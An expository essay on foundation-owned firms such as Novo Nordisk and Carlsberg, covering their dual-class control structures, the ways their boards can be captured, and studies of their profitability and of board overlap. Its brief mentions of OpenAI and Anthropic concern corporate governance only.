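# Foundation-owned firms as evidence on keeping mission owners independent

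## What is a foundation-owned firm, and what would count as capture of its owner?

A foundation-owned firm is a company in which a nonprofit foundation or charitable trust controls the votes. Like other companies, it sells products such as beer, insulin or wristwatches, competes for customers and usually tries to make a profit. Its owner is unusual because a foundation has no shareholders or members of its own who could claim its money. Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg, Bosch, Rolex and Ikea all have owners of this kind, as does Hershey in the United States. Scholars call such an owner an industrial or enterprise foundation; a plainer name is "controlling foundation".

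In most cases no outsider can vote out the foundation's board. Some of these companies have operated this way for more than a century, so they provide long-term evidence on whether an owner with a written purpose can stay independent of the company's managers, the founder's family, outside investors and the board's own members.

### How a founder hands over control

The typical founder is an entrepreneur near the end of a career who gives the company's shares to a newly created foundation. Thomsen (2012), in *What Do We Know (and Not Know) about Industrial Foundations?*, treats the irreversibility of this gift as a defining feature, so a family trust that relatives can later dissolve to take back the shares does not qualify. According to Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, founders want the company to outlive them as a kind of monument and hesitate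 to make it depend on descendants not yet born. Before 1987, Danish founders also had a tax incentive, because the law exempted such gifts from inheritance, wealth and capital gains taxes.

The founder writes a charter that sets the foundation's purpose and organisation. Under its charter, the Hempel Foundation, which owns a Danish paint maker, must put the continuation of the Hempel companies first and can give to cultural, scientific or humanitarian causes only from what is left, in amounts the board decides. Other charters forbid the sale of the company or reserve board seats for descendants. Carlsberg's includes a commitment to brew beer of the highest quality. Charters do change. Thomsen reports that the Carlsberg Foundation apparently got its regulator's permission to own a smaller part of the brewery, provided it kept control of the votes.

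The founder also picks the first board. After that, the sitting members usually choose their own successors, which makes the board self-electing. But some charters give a seat to the family or to an outside body, and the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation.

The operating company sits below the foundation and has its own board and executives. The foundation deals with it as any majority shareholder would, by voting at the annual meeting for the directors who hire and dismiss the chief executive. The degree of separation between the two levels varies greatly. At one extreme, Hansmann and Thomsen describe foundations with no staff or office, where the same people make up both boards and merely declare which body they are acting for. At the other, the boards have no members in common and the foundation works from its own premises. The simplest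 measure of this separation is board overlap, the share of a foundation's directors who also sit on the company's board.

### More votes than cash

A foundation can control a company without owning most of it. Many companies issue two classes of shares, A shares with several votes each and B shares with one. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. The foundation keeps 250 A shares with ten votes each, and the public buys 750 B shares.

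| Holder | Shares | Votes per share | Total votes | Part of capital | Part of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation (A shares) | 250 | 10 | 2,500 | 25% | 76.9% |
| Outside investors (B shares) | 750 | 1 | 750 | 75% | 23.1% |

The foundation receives 25 of every 100 kroner of dividend, and the investors receive 75. But even if every outside investor votes against the foundation, it wins by 2,500 votes to 750. More generally, if A shares make up a fraction *a* of the capital and carry *k* votes each, they hold *ka* / (*ka* + 1 − *a*) of the votes, which is more than half when *a* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). With ten votes per A share, a stake of just over 9 percent is enough for a majority. The company in the example could therefore sell B shares until the public held 2,499 of them, and the foundation would still have a majority.

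Novo Nordisk closely matches this example. Its A shares made up 24.07 percent of the capital and 76.02 percent of the votes in October 2025, based on the counts in Novo Nordisk's *Shares and Voting rights per 21 October 2025* (2025). The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds all the A shares through a holding company, and the foundation's articles forbid it to sell them, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*. In the United States, *From Chocolate to ChatGPT* (Kurie, 2025) reports that the Hershey Trust has about 28 percent of the equity and 80 percent of the votes in the Hershey chocolate company.

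Voting rights and cash-flow rights can belong to different bodies. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, by the law scholars Eldar and Ørberg, gives the example of the clothing company Patagonia, where a purpose trust holds the votes and a separate nonprofit directs 98 percent of the profits to environmental causes.

### How common the model is

Foundation ownership is centred in Denmark, where Hansmann and Thomsen found that foundations controlled a quarter of the 100 largest corporations. Estimates of foundation-owned firms' share of the Danish stock market vary. Thomsen and Kavadis (2022), in *Enterprise Foundations*, put it at about half but cite an international comparison that gives 40 percent, and Hansmann and Thomsen's earlier figure was 70 percent. A few giants, such as Novo Nordisk and the shipping group Maersk, make up so much of these totals that swings in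 their share prices probably explain much of the spread. Invest in Denmark's *Industrial Foundations* counts nearly 1,000 foundation-controlled companies, a tiny part of the country's 300,000 active businesses but half of its index of leading shares. Their share of jobs is smaller, at just over 6 percent of Danish employment according to Thomsen, writing for the Carlsberg Foundation.

Foundation-owned firms also have a sizeable presence in Austria, Sweden and the Netherlands. They are rare in the United States, where a 1969 tax law largely blocked them.

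Much of the Danish evidence comes from one research group around Steen Thomsen at Copenhagen Business School. In his 2012 survey, he acknowledges funding from the Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and Lundbeck foundations, among others. That is a reason to examine each study's methods closely, though it does not discredit the findings.

### Why standard theory expects trouble

Agency costs are the losses that arise when people who run something for others pursue their own ends. Three pressures hold these costs down in an ordinary listed company. Bad management lowers the share price, so a bidder can buy the company cheaply and replace the people in charge. Shareholders can vote directors out. Managers, and in many countries directors, hold shares or options, so they lose money when the company does badly.

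A controlling foundation removes all three at the top of the structure. Nobody can buy its block of votes without its consent, its board elects itself, and its directors earn a fixed fee. In Hansmann and Thomsen's Danish sample, that fee averaged a little over $13,000 a year, about a third of what directors of listed companies received, and one in ten foundation directors was unpaid. The average director was 64, too old for good work on the board to lead to a better job. The public regulator checks whether a foundation obeys the law and its charter, but has no say in business decisions. On this reasoning, foundation-owned firms should be slack and wasteful, and should hardly survive without tax favours.

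The contrast on pay is less stark than it first appears. Danish listed companies also mostly pay their directors fixed fees, and the national governance code advises against giving them share options. Foundation ownership also allows incentives lower down. Executives at Novo Nordisk, for example, receive cash bonuses and share-based awards. But under foundation ownership, no one at the very top grows richer when the company does well.

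The usual reply starts from the nondistribution constraint, the rule that those who control a nonprofit may not pay themselves its surplus. In 1980 Henry Hansmann, a Yale law professor, argued that this rule exists to reassure people who cannot check what they are getting. A donor to famine relief never sees the food arrive, and has more reason to trust an organisation whose managers cannot keep the money for themselves. A company's founder likewise cannot check what happens to the company after his or her death. Thomsen imagines a founder who cares only about the company's survival. The founder could burn the share certificates, but then the remaining shareholders would own everything, or managers and staff would take the value of the gift as higher pay. Leaving the shares to a body that can distribute profits only to charity prevents both outcomes.

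This answers only half of the objection, because the rule removes a reason to plunder the company but gives directors no reason to work hard at overseeing it. The conventional theory of nonprofits predicts that they will be more trustworthy but less efficient. Studies of profit have mostly failed to find that inefficiency in foundation-owned firms, so the directors' diligence still needs explaining. Hansmann and Thomsen conjecture that directors come to see themselves as the founder's heirs and act as "virtual owners", but they could not observe motives directly. In *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, Thomsen concedes that a board's commitment to efficiency ultimately depends on the individuals who serve. In 2026, after more than 30 years of study, he still called the model's success "somewhat a mystery" in *New CBS centre to shed light on the Danish ownership model*, Copenhagen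 Business School's announcement of a research centre on the subject.

Efficiency is also different from independence. A lazy but honest board would confirm the theory even though nobody had captured it, and a company can be very profitable under a captured board.

### Four routes of capture

A foundation is captured when its board comes to serve the people it should oversee, or its own members, instead of its stated purpose. Bad judgement is not capture, and neither is agreement with the company's managers, who may be right. The informative cases are decisions where the foundation's purpose conflicts with someone's private interest.

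The most immediate risk is capture by the company's managers. They know the business better than any foundation director can, and some foundation directors are current or former executives of the company. Thomsen borrows the economist Edward Glaeser's argument about American nonprofits that as an organisation grows and earns its own income, it needs its donors less, and power passes to the professionals who run it. In a foundation-owned firm, the signs would be many people sitting on both boards, retired company executives chairing the foundation, a failing chief executive keeping the job, and profits accumulating in the company to finance growth.

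Some foundations start out under management's influence. Thomsen distinguishes foundations created by an owner who gave up a fortune from those created by managers who converted a savings bank into a company. Denmark allowed such conversions in 1988. Only six of the 17 savings associations that converted survived to 2009, and Hansmann and Thomsen note that weak monitoring by the foundations' directors was partly blamed. Banks with all kinds of owners were failing in many countries in 2008, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

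Capture by the founding family is harder to recognise, because the founder may have wanted the family there. Around half of the large Danish foundations no longer have family ties, and relatives fill about a tenth of all board seats. Thomsen suspects that some founders used the structure mainly to escape wealth and succession taxes while keeping the family in charge. Family influence beyond what the charter grants is a sign of capture, as when relatives hold more seats than it reserves for them, get executive posts without competition, or receive money that the purpose does not cover. In a 1965 report, the US Treasury complained of foundations that were in effect tax-favoured family businesses.

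Eldar and Ørberg think regulators worry too much about founders and donors. In their view, a donor's influence does harm only if the donor also has money in the company, since a donor without a stake normally wants the mission to succeed. The argument is persuasive for dividends but less so for salaries, prestige and control of a firm that bears the family name, because a relative can want all of these without owning a share.

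Eldar and Ørberg identify two ways outside investors can gain influence over a foundation even when the split between A and B shares leaves it with voting control. An investor can give money to the foundation and expect favourable treatment in return, or the company can come to depend so heavily on an investor's capital that the foundation is afraid to use its votes. Their main example is OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, whose nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated him within days under pressure from staff and from Microsoft, the company's largest investor. The signs of such capture, which share registers would not show, are that the foundation reverses a decision it had the formal power to make after an investor threatens to withdraw, or that the company's terms are rewritten in the investors' favour.

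Trustees may also serve themselves. The nondistribution constraint stops them from paying themselves a dividend, but generous fees, contracts with their own firms and projects they enjoy can all pass as costs. Eldar and Ørberg cite a Danish foundation that spent its entire income on maintaining a holiday house used mainly by its board members, until the authorities intervened and the board had to sell it. Signs of this in the accounts include unusually high fees, transactions with related parties and spending that the charter does not mention. Average fees in Denmark are low, which is evidence against widespread self-enrichment there. Hansmann and Thomsen add that very few cases of self-dealing have surfaced, and that audited reports must disclose any transaction with a conflict of interest. These disclosures would not reveal a subtler form of self-serving, in which board members stay too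 long and choose successors who will not challenge them.

The same fact can fit several of these routes to capture. Keeping profits in the company may suit a manager who wants a bigger company, a family that wants a richer one, or an investor who prefers growth to dividends, but it may also be prudent. To tell which explanation is right, one has to know who proposed the decision, who gained from it, and whether the board ever decided against that party's wishes.

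### What the foundation wants the company for

The damage that capture does depends on the company's role in the mission. Eldar and Ørberg distinguish income-generating firms, which a nonprofit controls mainly to obtain money for charity, from socially oriented firms, which carry out the mission through their own conduct. Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg, Rolex and Hershey are income-generating firms that earn money while a foundation or a school does the charitable work. Greyston Bakery in the United States is a socially oriented firm. It hires people without interviews or background checks, so that former prisoners and others whom employers turn away can find work. In Norway, the foundation Det Norske Veritas controls another socially oriented firm, DNV AS, which sets and certifies safety standards for ships and energy installations.

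Mission drift, a gradual departure from the stated purpose, can happen with both income-generating and socially oriented firms. With an income-generating firm, the nonprofit drifts when profits stay in the company, or reach the foundation but aren't distributed. This was once common. A Danish government survey found that 64.4 percent of enterprise foundations distributed nothing in 1982, and that 78 percent of their income that year went into consolidation. In one later case, a company wholly owned by a foundation paid out only 6 percent of its surplus, and just half of that went to the foundation's stated purposes. Eldar and Ørberg judge that regulation has since dealt with most of the problem. With a socially oriented firm, the company drifts by putting profit ahead of the mission, which is a permanent temptation because the mission costs money. For example, a bakery founded to employ people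 who struggle to find work might start to hire the applicants who are easiest to employ.

Annual accounts show how much a company pays to charity, but no comparable figure shows whether it has developed a technology responsibly. Outside investors and the foundation both want profit from an income-generating firm and argue mostly about when to pay it out, whereas investors' interests in a socially oriented firm conflict with the purpose itself. A foundation that needs only income from its company can also sell it and continue its work. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, did this in 1995, when it sold its remaining shares in the drug company Wellcome and put the money into a diversified portfolio. If the trust's mission had been to make the company act in a certain way, the sale would have ended its power to do so.

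AI developers have drawn new attention to the model because they need far more capital than a charity can raise, yet say a public mission should govern what they build. *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Eldar and Ørberg, Bloomberg Government, 2026) classifies Anthropic as socially oriented and OpenAI, since its 2025 restructuring, as primarily income-generating.

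Eldar and Ørberg hold that every nonprofit-controlled business fits one of their two types or combines them, but many Danish charters fit awkwardly. The Hempel charter ranks the company's continuation above charity, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation must provide a stable basis for its companies' business as well as support science. Thomsen uses the term "business foundation" for a foundation whose declared goal is to run a business, and sees a particular risk that the board will make this goal meaningless by interpreting it as whatever the company happens to be doing. A board that approved every plan the company's managers put forward could then claim to be faithful to the founder, and an outsider would struggle to show otherwise unless the charter also specified something definite, such as the industry or the country of the head office.

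## Do firms owned by foundations perform as badly as theory predicts?

Most studies find no evidence that foundation-owned firms earn less than their rivals, though the results depend on which rivals the researchers chose. Agency cost theory predicts that these firms will be slack, which should lower their earnings.

The studies mainly use two measures. Return on assets is a company's yearly profit before interest and tax as a percentage of its total assets. Tobin's q is the market value of the company's shares plus its debt, divided by the book value of its assets. A high q means investors expect the company to earn well from its assets.

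### Denmark since the 1980s

Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, drew his sample from the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992 and found that foundation-owned firms did slightly better than family-owned or widely held ones. In a later review of the field, Thomsen (2018), in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, describes the differences in return on assets and return on equity as statistically insignificant. The foundation-owned firms reached this ordinary return by an unusual route. Return on assets is the product of two ratios:

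profit / assets = (profit / sales) × (sales / assets)

The foundation-owned firms kept more profit from each krone of sales but made fewer sales per krone of assets, and the two differences roughly cancelled out. This pattern is typical of businesses that need a lot of capital and research, and Thomsen found that foundation-owned firms tended to specialise in such businesses.

In 1999 Thomsen looked for hidden advantages that might make up for bad oversight, and rejected monopoly profits, tax favours and monitoring by creditors as explanations. Hansmann and Thomsen reject them for similar reasons. The firms operate in many industries and sell more abroad than other Danish companies do. They pay the same taxes as their rivals once the founder's gift is complete. They also have less debt, so lenders have less reason to monitor them.

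Managers prepare the accounts, so accounting profit may overstate their performance. Thomsen and Rose therefore used share prices in *Foundation ownership and financial performance* (2002; journal version 2004). They studied 171 companies listed in Copenhagen throughout 1996–1999, 20 of them under a foundation's majority control. Shareholders' risk-adjusted returns did not differ significantly between those 20 companies and the rest. But investors who expect a foundation to be a bad owner will pay less for the shares and then earn a normal return, so this result is weak evidence of how well the companies were run.

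Tobin's q does not have that problem. It was about 1.5 higher in the foundation-owned firms, against a sample average of 1.45, though the difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. The size of the difference is unreliable because two companies in the sample had values of 16.4 and 14.7, enough to distort a comparison with a group of 20. Thomsen and Rose report that their basic result, that foundation-owned firms did no worse, held in every alternative specification they tried.

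### Germany, Sweden and a worldwide sample

How well German foundation-owned firms perform depends on which firms they are compared with. Herrmann and Franke (2002), in *Performance and Policy of Foundation-owned Firms in Germany*, found that they performed slightly better than listed corporations, although they used more labour and produced less per worker. Draheim and Franke (2017), in *Foundation Owned Firms*, found that they performed slightly worse than family firms.

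According to Thomsen, an earlier version of Draheim and Franke's work found a significant gap only in return on equity. Low borrowing alone can produce such a gap. Before tax, return on equity equals *r* + (*r* − *i*) × *D*/*E*, where *r* is the return on assets, *i* the interest rate, and *D*/*E* the ratio of debt to equity. A company that earns 10 percent on its assets and borrows at 4 percent has a return on equity of 16 percent when its debt equals its equity, but 13 percent when its debt is half its equity.

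Thomsen's review also covers Dzansi's study of 26 listed Swedish companies in which foundations owned more than 20 percent. Dzansi measured how much market value each company added for each krona of new investment. The 26 did better than companies with scattered shareholders and about as well as those with a different kind of large owner, such as a family. This suggests that a foundation may help a company simply because it is a large owner.

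Other evidence in the same review is less favourable. When German foundations announced they were reducing their stakes in firms, the firms' share prices rose, perhaps because investors expected a takeover. Italian banks owned by foundations have more bad loans and less core capital than other banks, and local politicians dominate the foundations' boards.

*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) is the best comparison published since 2020. It matched listed foundation-owned firms worldwide with family-owned and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industry. A company counted as foundation-owned if a foundation was its largest owner and held at least 20 percent of the votes. The sample covers 296 companies, 97 of them foundation-owned, from 2001 to 2020. Average return on assets, measured before depreciation, was 12.1 percent in the foundation-owned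 firms and 10.0 percent in the others. Average q was 1.63 in the foundation-owned firms and 1.32 in the others. After adjustment for size, debt, age and other differences, the foundation-owned firms were ahead by 2.8 percentage points in return on assets and 0.54 in q.

A few very successful companies account for much of the gap in q. At the lower and upper quartiles, the adjusted gap shrinks to 0.07 and 0.14, while the gap in return on assets stays at about 1.5 points. The gap in q was about 1.0 larger in pharmaceuticals, medical equipment and health care than elsewhere. Schröder and Thomsen think this is because customers in these industries cannot easily judge quality and so value an owner with less reason to cheat them. Like Thomsen's 2012 survey, the study had funding from foundations that own companies. Even so, its results make it unlikely that listed foundation-owned firms are generally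 slack.

### Steady owners and cautious finance

*Industrial Foundations as Long-term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) studied firms' behaviour rather than their profits. The researchers followed 394 Danish foundation-owned firms from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 other companies, leaving out financial firms and the very smallest. The foundation-owned firms averaged 817 employees and the others 38, so the researchers repeated each comparison with large companies only and with family firms only. The table gives the differences after statistical adjustment, and its last row is the sum of two of the paper's estimates.

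| Foundation-owned firms compared with | All other firms | Other large firms | Family firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in the largest owner's stake (percentage points) | −3.5 | −2.7 | −2.6 |
| Equity as a share of assets (percentage points) | +11 | +8 | +6 |
| Managers leaving per firm per year, after a year without a loss | −0.070 | −0.077 | −0.027 |
| Managers leaving per firm per year, after a loss | +0.016 | −0.022 | +0.074 |

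The stability of ownership is unsurprising, since many charters forbid the foundation to sell. The low debt matters more for oversight. Equity financed 52 percent of assets in foundation-owned firms and 42 percent in others. This protects the company in a recession, but it also means less scrutiny from lenders, who might otherwise question managers' plans.

Foundation-owned firms also last longer. Their estimated chance of surviving beyond 40 years was 30 percent, against 10 percent for other companies. Much of this gap is an artefact, because founders typically give a company away when it is about 30 years old, and companies that failed before then could not become foundation-owned. Thomsen and colleagues reply that the gap persists among companies that reached 30. Of these, 80 percent of the ordinary companies had gone by the age of 60, compared with 30 percent of the foundation-owned ones.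 This only partly answers the objection, because some founders hand over their companies later. A company handed over at 50 must already have survived from 30 to 50, which raises the survival rate of the foundation-owned group. The survival curves also do not adjust for company size.

### Patience or entrenchment?

Either patient ownership or weak oversight could explain the low manager turnover in the third row of the table. A patient owner lets managers finish projects that take ten years to pay off and does not dismiss them over one bad quarter. But managers would also stay a long time if the foundation's board were too weak, too friendly or too badly informed to remove them.

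In the Danish data, manager departures after a loss rose by 0.112 per firm per year in foundation-owned firms, compared with 0.026 in other firms. This increase wiped out the usual difference in departures between the two groups. The difference between foundation-owned and family firms in their response to a loss was even larger, and Thomsen and colleagues suggest that owner-managers find it hard to dismiss themselves or their relatives. These results count against the idea that managers of foundation-owned firms are safe whatever happens. They also don't fit a simple explanation based on patience, since a patient owner should react less to a single bad year.

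A third possibility is that foundations leave managers alone as long as the company makes money and step in when it stops. That would protect the company from collapse but not from mediocre returns. A company that earns 5 percent a year while its competitors earn 10 never reports a loss, so its chief executive would never trigger the reaction that the study measured.

Two gaps in the data leave it unclear whether boards are patient or managers are entrenched. The researchers could not tell dismissals from retirements or resignations, and the extra reaction to losses was not statistically significant among large companies, where a professional manager is most likely to dominate the board. A better test would use the reasons for each departure and compare the company with its competitors over several years. If the board were patient, managers who survived a weak period would on average close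 the gap with competitors. If the managers were entrenched, they would stay even though the gap lasted. It would also help to know whether departing chief executives left altogether or moved up to the foundation's board.

### Are the comparisons fair?

The favourable results could come from how the samples were formed. Hansmann and Thomsen note that larger foreign companies often buy profitable Danish ones, which then leave the stock exchange and the studies based on it. Foundations generally refuse to sell, so their best companies stay in the sample while some of their best competitors drop out. Hansmann and Thomsen don't correct for this. They reply that foundation-owned firms still earn about as much as other Danish companies, and that Denmark is among the world's most prosperous countries. That reply is weak because Denmark's prosperity doesn't show how profitable the missing companies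 would have been. A worldwide sample doesn't remove the problem either, since a takeover ends a company's listing in any country.

A shortage of capital can also raise a company's average return while reducing the value it creates. Suppose a company can choose among four projects, each costing 100, that return 20, 16, 12 and 9 a year, and that capital costs 8 percent a year. A company with enough money takes all four, earning 14.25 percent on average and 25 a year more than its capital costs. A company whose foundation won't let it borrow or issue shares might afford only the first two, earning 18 percent on average but only 20 a year more than its capital costs.

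Growth figures support this suspicion. Thomsen reports a 2014 study by Børsting and colleagues in which sales at Danish foundation-owned firms grew by 4.8 percent a year between 2000 and 2012, compared with 6.7 percent at other firms. Over twelve years, those rates amount to total growth of 76 percent for foundation-owned firms and 118 percent for the others. *Foundation ownership and firm growth* (2023) also reports slower sales growth, with the largest shortfall among the fastest-growing companies, but no difference in staff growth. However, Schröder and Thomsen found that listed foundation-owned firms spent about one percentage point more of their assets on capital investment each year than their matched competitors did. Lack of money may therefore hold back small and unlisted firms more than large listed ones.

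In Denmark, how foundation-owned firms compare with others depends on their size. Børsting and colleagues included small unlisted companies and found that foundation-owned firms as a whole had a lower return on assets than other firms. The large ones did better than other large companies, but the small ones did worse than other small companies. Thomsen replies that the large firms account for most of the economic activity, so foundation-owned firms do better overall when each company is weighted by size. Weighting by size is a good way to measure what foundations do to the Danish economy, while a simple count is better for judging whether a self-electing board can oversee a company, because each foundation is one trial of that. On a simple count, the foundations did less well. Small firms may suffer because they face stronger competition and have less cash of their own. The worldwide data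 complicate this picture, since Schröder and Thomsen found that listed foundation-owned firms had a return on assets about three percentage points lower than unlisted ones of similar size.

The most serious objection is that founders seldom set up a foundation to preserve a failing business, so the companies that foundations receive are probably already better than average. Schröder and Thomsen answer that the foundations in their sample had held their stakes for an average of 44 years, while research on profits suggests that unusually high returns tend to fade within about five years. They also found that companies whose foundations had been in control for more than 45 years did better than those with newer foundations, whose advantage in return on assets was insignificant.

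The argument from time is strong, but the comparison of old and new foundations is weaker. Companies that did badly under a foundation may have gone bankrupt or been sold, leaving the successes in the older group. Thomsen's 1999 study also found the opposite pattern for company age, with foundation-owned firms performing relatively worse as they grew older.

The most direct test is to follow companies as they change owners. In 2015, Kuhn and Thomsen compared companies that switched to foundation ownership with similar ones that did not, and found no significant effect on performance. If that result is right, foundation ownership neither damages a company nor explains the higher profits in the worldwide sample. Schröder and Thomsen claim only that foundation ownership is financially competitive when founders choose it, not that it causes good performance.

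### What profit reveals about independence

If managers' looting or idleness were common and costly, these studies would have found lower returns on assets. Managers whom owners don't control often hoard profits or buy other companies to build an empire. But Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation-owned firms paid out about nine percentage points more of their net income as dividends than comparable firms did. When the foundation-owned firms announced acquisitions, their shares beat the market by 1.4 percent over eleven days, compared with 0.7 percent for other buyers. They also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings, which makes their reported profits more credible.

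The worldwide study could not detect smaller abuses. If insiders diverted 2 percent of profits, a return on assets of 10 percent would fall to 9.8 percent, and the study's margin of error is many times larger than that 0.2-point drop. An average also doesn't show how individual firms perform. Sitkoff and Klick, for example, interpreted Hershey's share price as evidence of waste under its trust.

Good profits don't prove that the foundation's board is doing its job. Thomsen and Rose point out that a company in a competitive market must make money to survive, whatever its owner wants. Customers and competitors may be disciplining the company while the board does very little. Capture by outside investors would be even harder to detect from profits, because investors want profit and a foundation that served them would probably look better on every measure used here.

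Financial returns alone can't show whether a firm is keeping to a mission beyond profit. At a socially oriented firm such as Greyston Bakery, profit could rise because of better management or because the firm was quietly retreating from its mission, and the return on assets would look the same. There is some separate evidence on mission. Schröder and Thomsen (2025) found in *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* that listed foundation-owned firms had higher environmental and social ratings than matched companies between 2003 and 2020, and kept up their environmental and social activities during the financial crisis. Their financial study also found that such firms are more likely to publish a statement of purpose beyond profit. But publishing a statement costs almost nothing, and a general rating does not measure whether a company followed the specific instructions in its charter.

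## Does distance between the foundation's board and the company improve oversight?

Foundations differ widely in how separate they are from their companies, and average profits don't show these differences. If managers can win over a self-electing board, oversight should be weakest where the same people sit on both boards. Hansmann and Thomsen tested this by comparing foundation-owned firms with one another instead of with investor-owned rivals. In several Danish industries, foundation-owned firms are so much larger than the others that it is hard to find comparable firms with different owners.

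Hansmann and Thomsen started from a government list of about 1,100 industrial foundations. They kept non-financial companies that had at least 50 employees, 30 million kroner in assets or 40 million kroner in sales in 2006, and in which the foundation held more than half of the votes. This left 110 companies, which they followed for about five years each between 2003 and 2008. The median company had 256 employees, so the typical company was mid-sized and much smaller than Novo Nordisk. Return on assets averaged 5.0 percent. Their 2018 draft gives the detailed results. In the version published in the *Journal of Legal Analysis* in 2021, they again studied 110 companies and again described the link between foundation governance and performance as strong and robust.

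### The Foundation Governance Index

The Foundation Governance Index counts how many of six features are present. No company can score on all six, because its outside shares cannot be both privately held and publicly traded, so the highest possible score is 5.

Two invented examples show how much the distance between a foundation and its company can vary. The Alder Foundation owns all of a furniture maker. All five of its directors sit on the company's board, its only address is the factory's, and its charter does not mention charity. The Birch Foundation owns all of a small software company and 60 percent of a pump manufacturer whose other shares trade on the Copenhagen stock exchange. Only one of its seven directors sits on the pump manufacturer's board. It rents an office in another town, and its charter lets it support any good cause.

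| Feature | Earns a point if | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board separation | No more than two people sit on both boards | 0 | 1 |
| Private outside owners | The foundation owns less than 100% of the shares, and the rest do not trade publicly | 0 | 0 |
| Listed shares | The outside shares trade on a stock exchange | 0 | 1 |
| Multiple companies | The foundation owns more than one company | 0 | 1 |
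| Physical separation | The foundation and the company have different addresses | 0 | 1 |
| Charitable purpose | The charter has a general charitable purpose | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 0 | 5 |

Hansmann and Thomsen expected each feature to make the directors look at the company as an owner would. When the same people sit on both boards, they have to monitor themselves. Private co-owners may complain when results are poor, and a share price gives directors an outside valuation of the company that they can't avoid. A second company gives directors something to compare the first with, and makes it more believable that the foundation might sell one. A separate office should help directors keep their perspective. If the charter calls for gifts to charity, the directors have a reason to want profits.

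The charity feature is the most doubtful of these. A foundation that may support only medical research gets no point, because its purpose covers a single field. Yet it may want money for its laboratories more than a foundation with a vague duty to do good does. Hansmann and Thomsen concede that they may have scored this feature the wrong way round.

### Higher scores, higher profits

Average return on assets was 3.3 percent among companies with a score of 0 and 2.9 percent among those with a score of 1. It rose to 4.1, 6.1, 9.7 and 12.6 percent at scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5. Only 13 percent of the observations, or about 14 companies, had scores of 4 or 5. Because larger companies tended to have higher scores, this group probably includes some of Denmark's largest companies.

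To allow for such differences, Hansmann and Thomsen estimated this equation:

return on assets = constant + 1.108 × index + 0.577 × ln(assets) − 0.008 × ln(age) + year effect + industry effect

The equation predicts that a company with a score of 4 will earn 3.3 percentage points more on its assets than a company of the same size and age, in the same industry and year, with a score of 1. The simple averages for those two scores differ by 6.8 points, so about half of the raw gap disappears once companies are alike in other respects. The remaining difference is still large, because it equals 1.1 points of return for each point on the index, more than a fifth of the average company's return. The margin of error around that 1.1-point estimate is wide, from about 0.3 to 2 points.

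The estimate barely changed when Hansmann and Thomsen also controlled for the size of both boards, employee representation and whether a relative of the founder sat on the foundation's board. Companies with higher scores also had faster sales growth, which makes it less likely that they reached high average returns simply by turning down good projects for lack of capital.

### Some overlap did better than none

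Companies that shared at most two directors with their foundation earned 6.4 percent on their assets, compared with 3.8 percent for companies that shared more. The pattern is less clear in a finer breakdown.

| Share of the foundation's directors who also serve at the company | Part of all observations | Average return on assets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 3.5% |
| Up to 25% | 16% | 9.4% |
| Over 25%, up to 50% | 17% | 4.5% |
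| Over 50%, up to 75% | 18% | 3.9% |
| Over 75%, but not all | 3% | 4.5% |
| All | 39% | 4.0% |

Profits were notably higher only where the two boards had a small overlap, so they do not rise steadily with distance. Foundations that shared no directors with the company had slightly less profitable companies than foundations whose whole board served at the company, even though the index gives them the full point for separation. Hansmann and Thomsen conjecture that one or two shared directors keep the foundation informed while leaving its other directors free to judge the managers from outside. This is plausible, since a foundation with nobody inside the company has to rely on what the managers choose to report.

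But the best band contains only about 18 companies, and the band without overlap about eight. The averages are also not adjusted for company size. Large companies earned more in this sample, and they probably have larger boards, while small boards can hardly enter the best band. On a board of three, one shared director makes an overlap of 33 percent, and two shared directors stay within 25 percent only if the board has at least eight members. When Hansmann and Thomsen allowed for five years of one company not being five independent cases, the differences among the bands as a whole were significant only at the 10 percent level, although the best band's lead survived.

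A bigger difficulty is that measures of board overlap count two opposite arrangements the same way, as one shared director. A foundation may put one of its directors on the company's board to oversee the managers. Or the company's chief executive may sit on the foundation's board and help choose the people who will judge his or her work, which risks giving management control over its own overseers.

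The 2018 draft emphasised separation, but Thomsen has since put more weight on the foundation's presence in the company. *Hvad viser forskningen om den danske fondsmodel som ejerform?* (Thomsen, 2026), a Danish review for the Carlsberg Foundation's 150th anniversary, describes the 2021 study as showing that the foundations behind the best-run companies engage through board representation, and that this is associated with higher profitability. Both descriptions fit the band of small overlap, but the draft would lead a founder to keep the boards apart, while the review would lead a founder to put someone from the foundation on the company's board.

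About a third of the foundations had their own chief executive, and their companies' return on assets was 2.8 percentage points lower than that of others with the same index score and size. This is also hard to reconcile with a simple preference for distance, because a full-time executive who answers only to the foundation should make it less dependent on the company's managers. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that an executive who deals with one company all day may come to identify with it and influence the board to do the same. Foundations may also hire a chief executive when the company is already in trouble, which this comparison would not reveal.

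### Did the structure cause the profits?

A company's success may lead to more distance from the foundation's board, rather than result from it. A profitable company can list its shares more easily, and its dividends can pay for a second company and a separate office. Hansmann and Thomsen accept that this may explain part of the correlation. They also warn against concluding that a foundation could double its company's returns by cutting the number of shared directors from three to two.

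Their main reply is that the structures were partly accidental. If every foundation had chosen the arrangement that suited its company best, comparing the companies would reveal little, because each would already be doing as well as it could. But the directors they talked to had no settled view on whether the foundation's structure affected the company. The first boards mostly reflected the founder's family and friends, and later boards followed custom and the charter. Most foundations even lacked the distance that the hypothesis links to better oversight, since at 60 percent of the companies a majority of the foundation's directors also served at the company.

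Historical accident is not the same as random assignment, though. A founder with many capable friends might have built both a better company and a more independent board, so the two could go together without one causing the other. The argument also applies only to the period it describes. After a government committee reported on the subject in 2012, Denmark adopted a rule that discourages majority overlap, so boards today are more likely to have chosen their structure deliberately.

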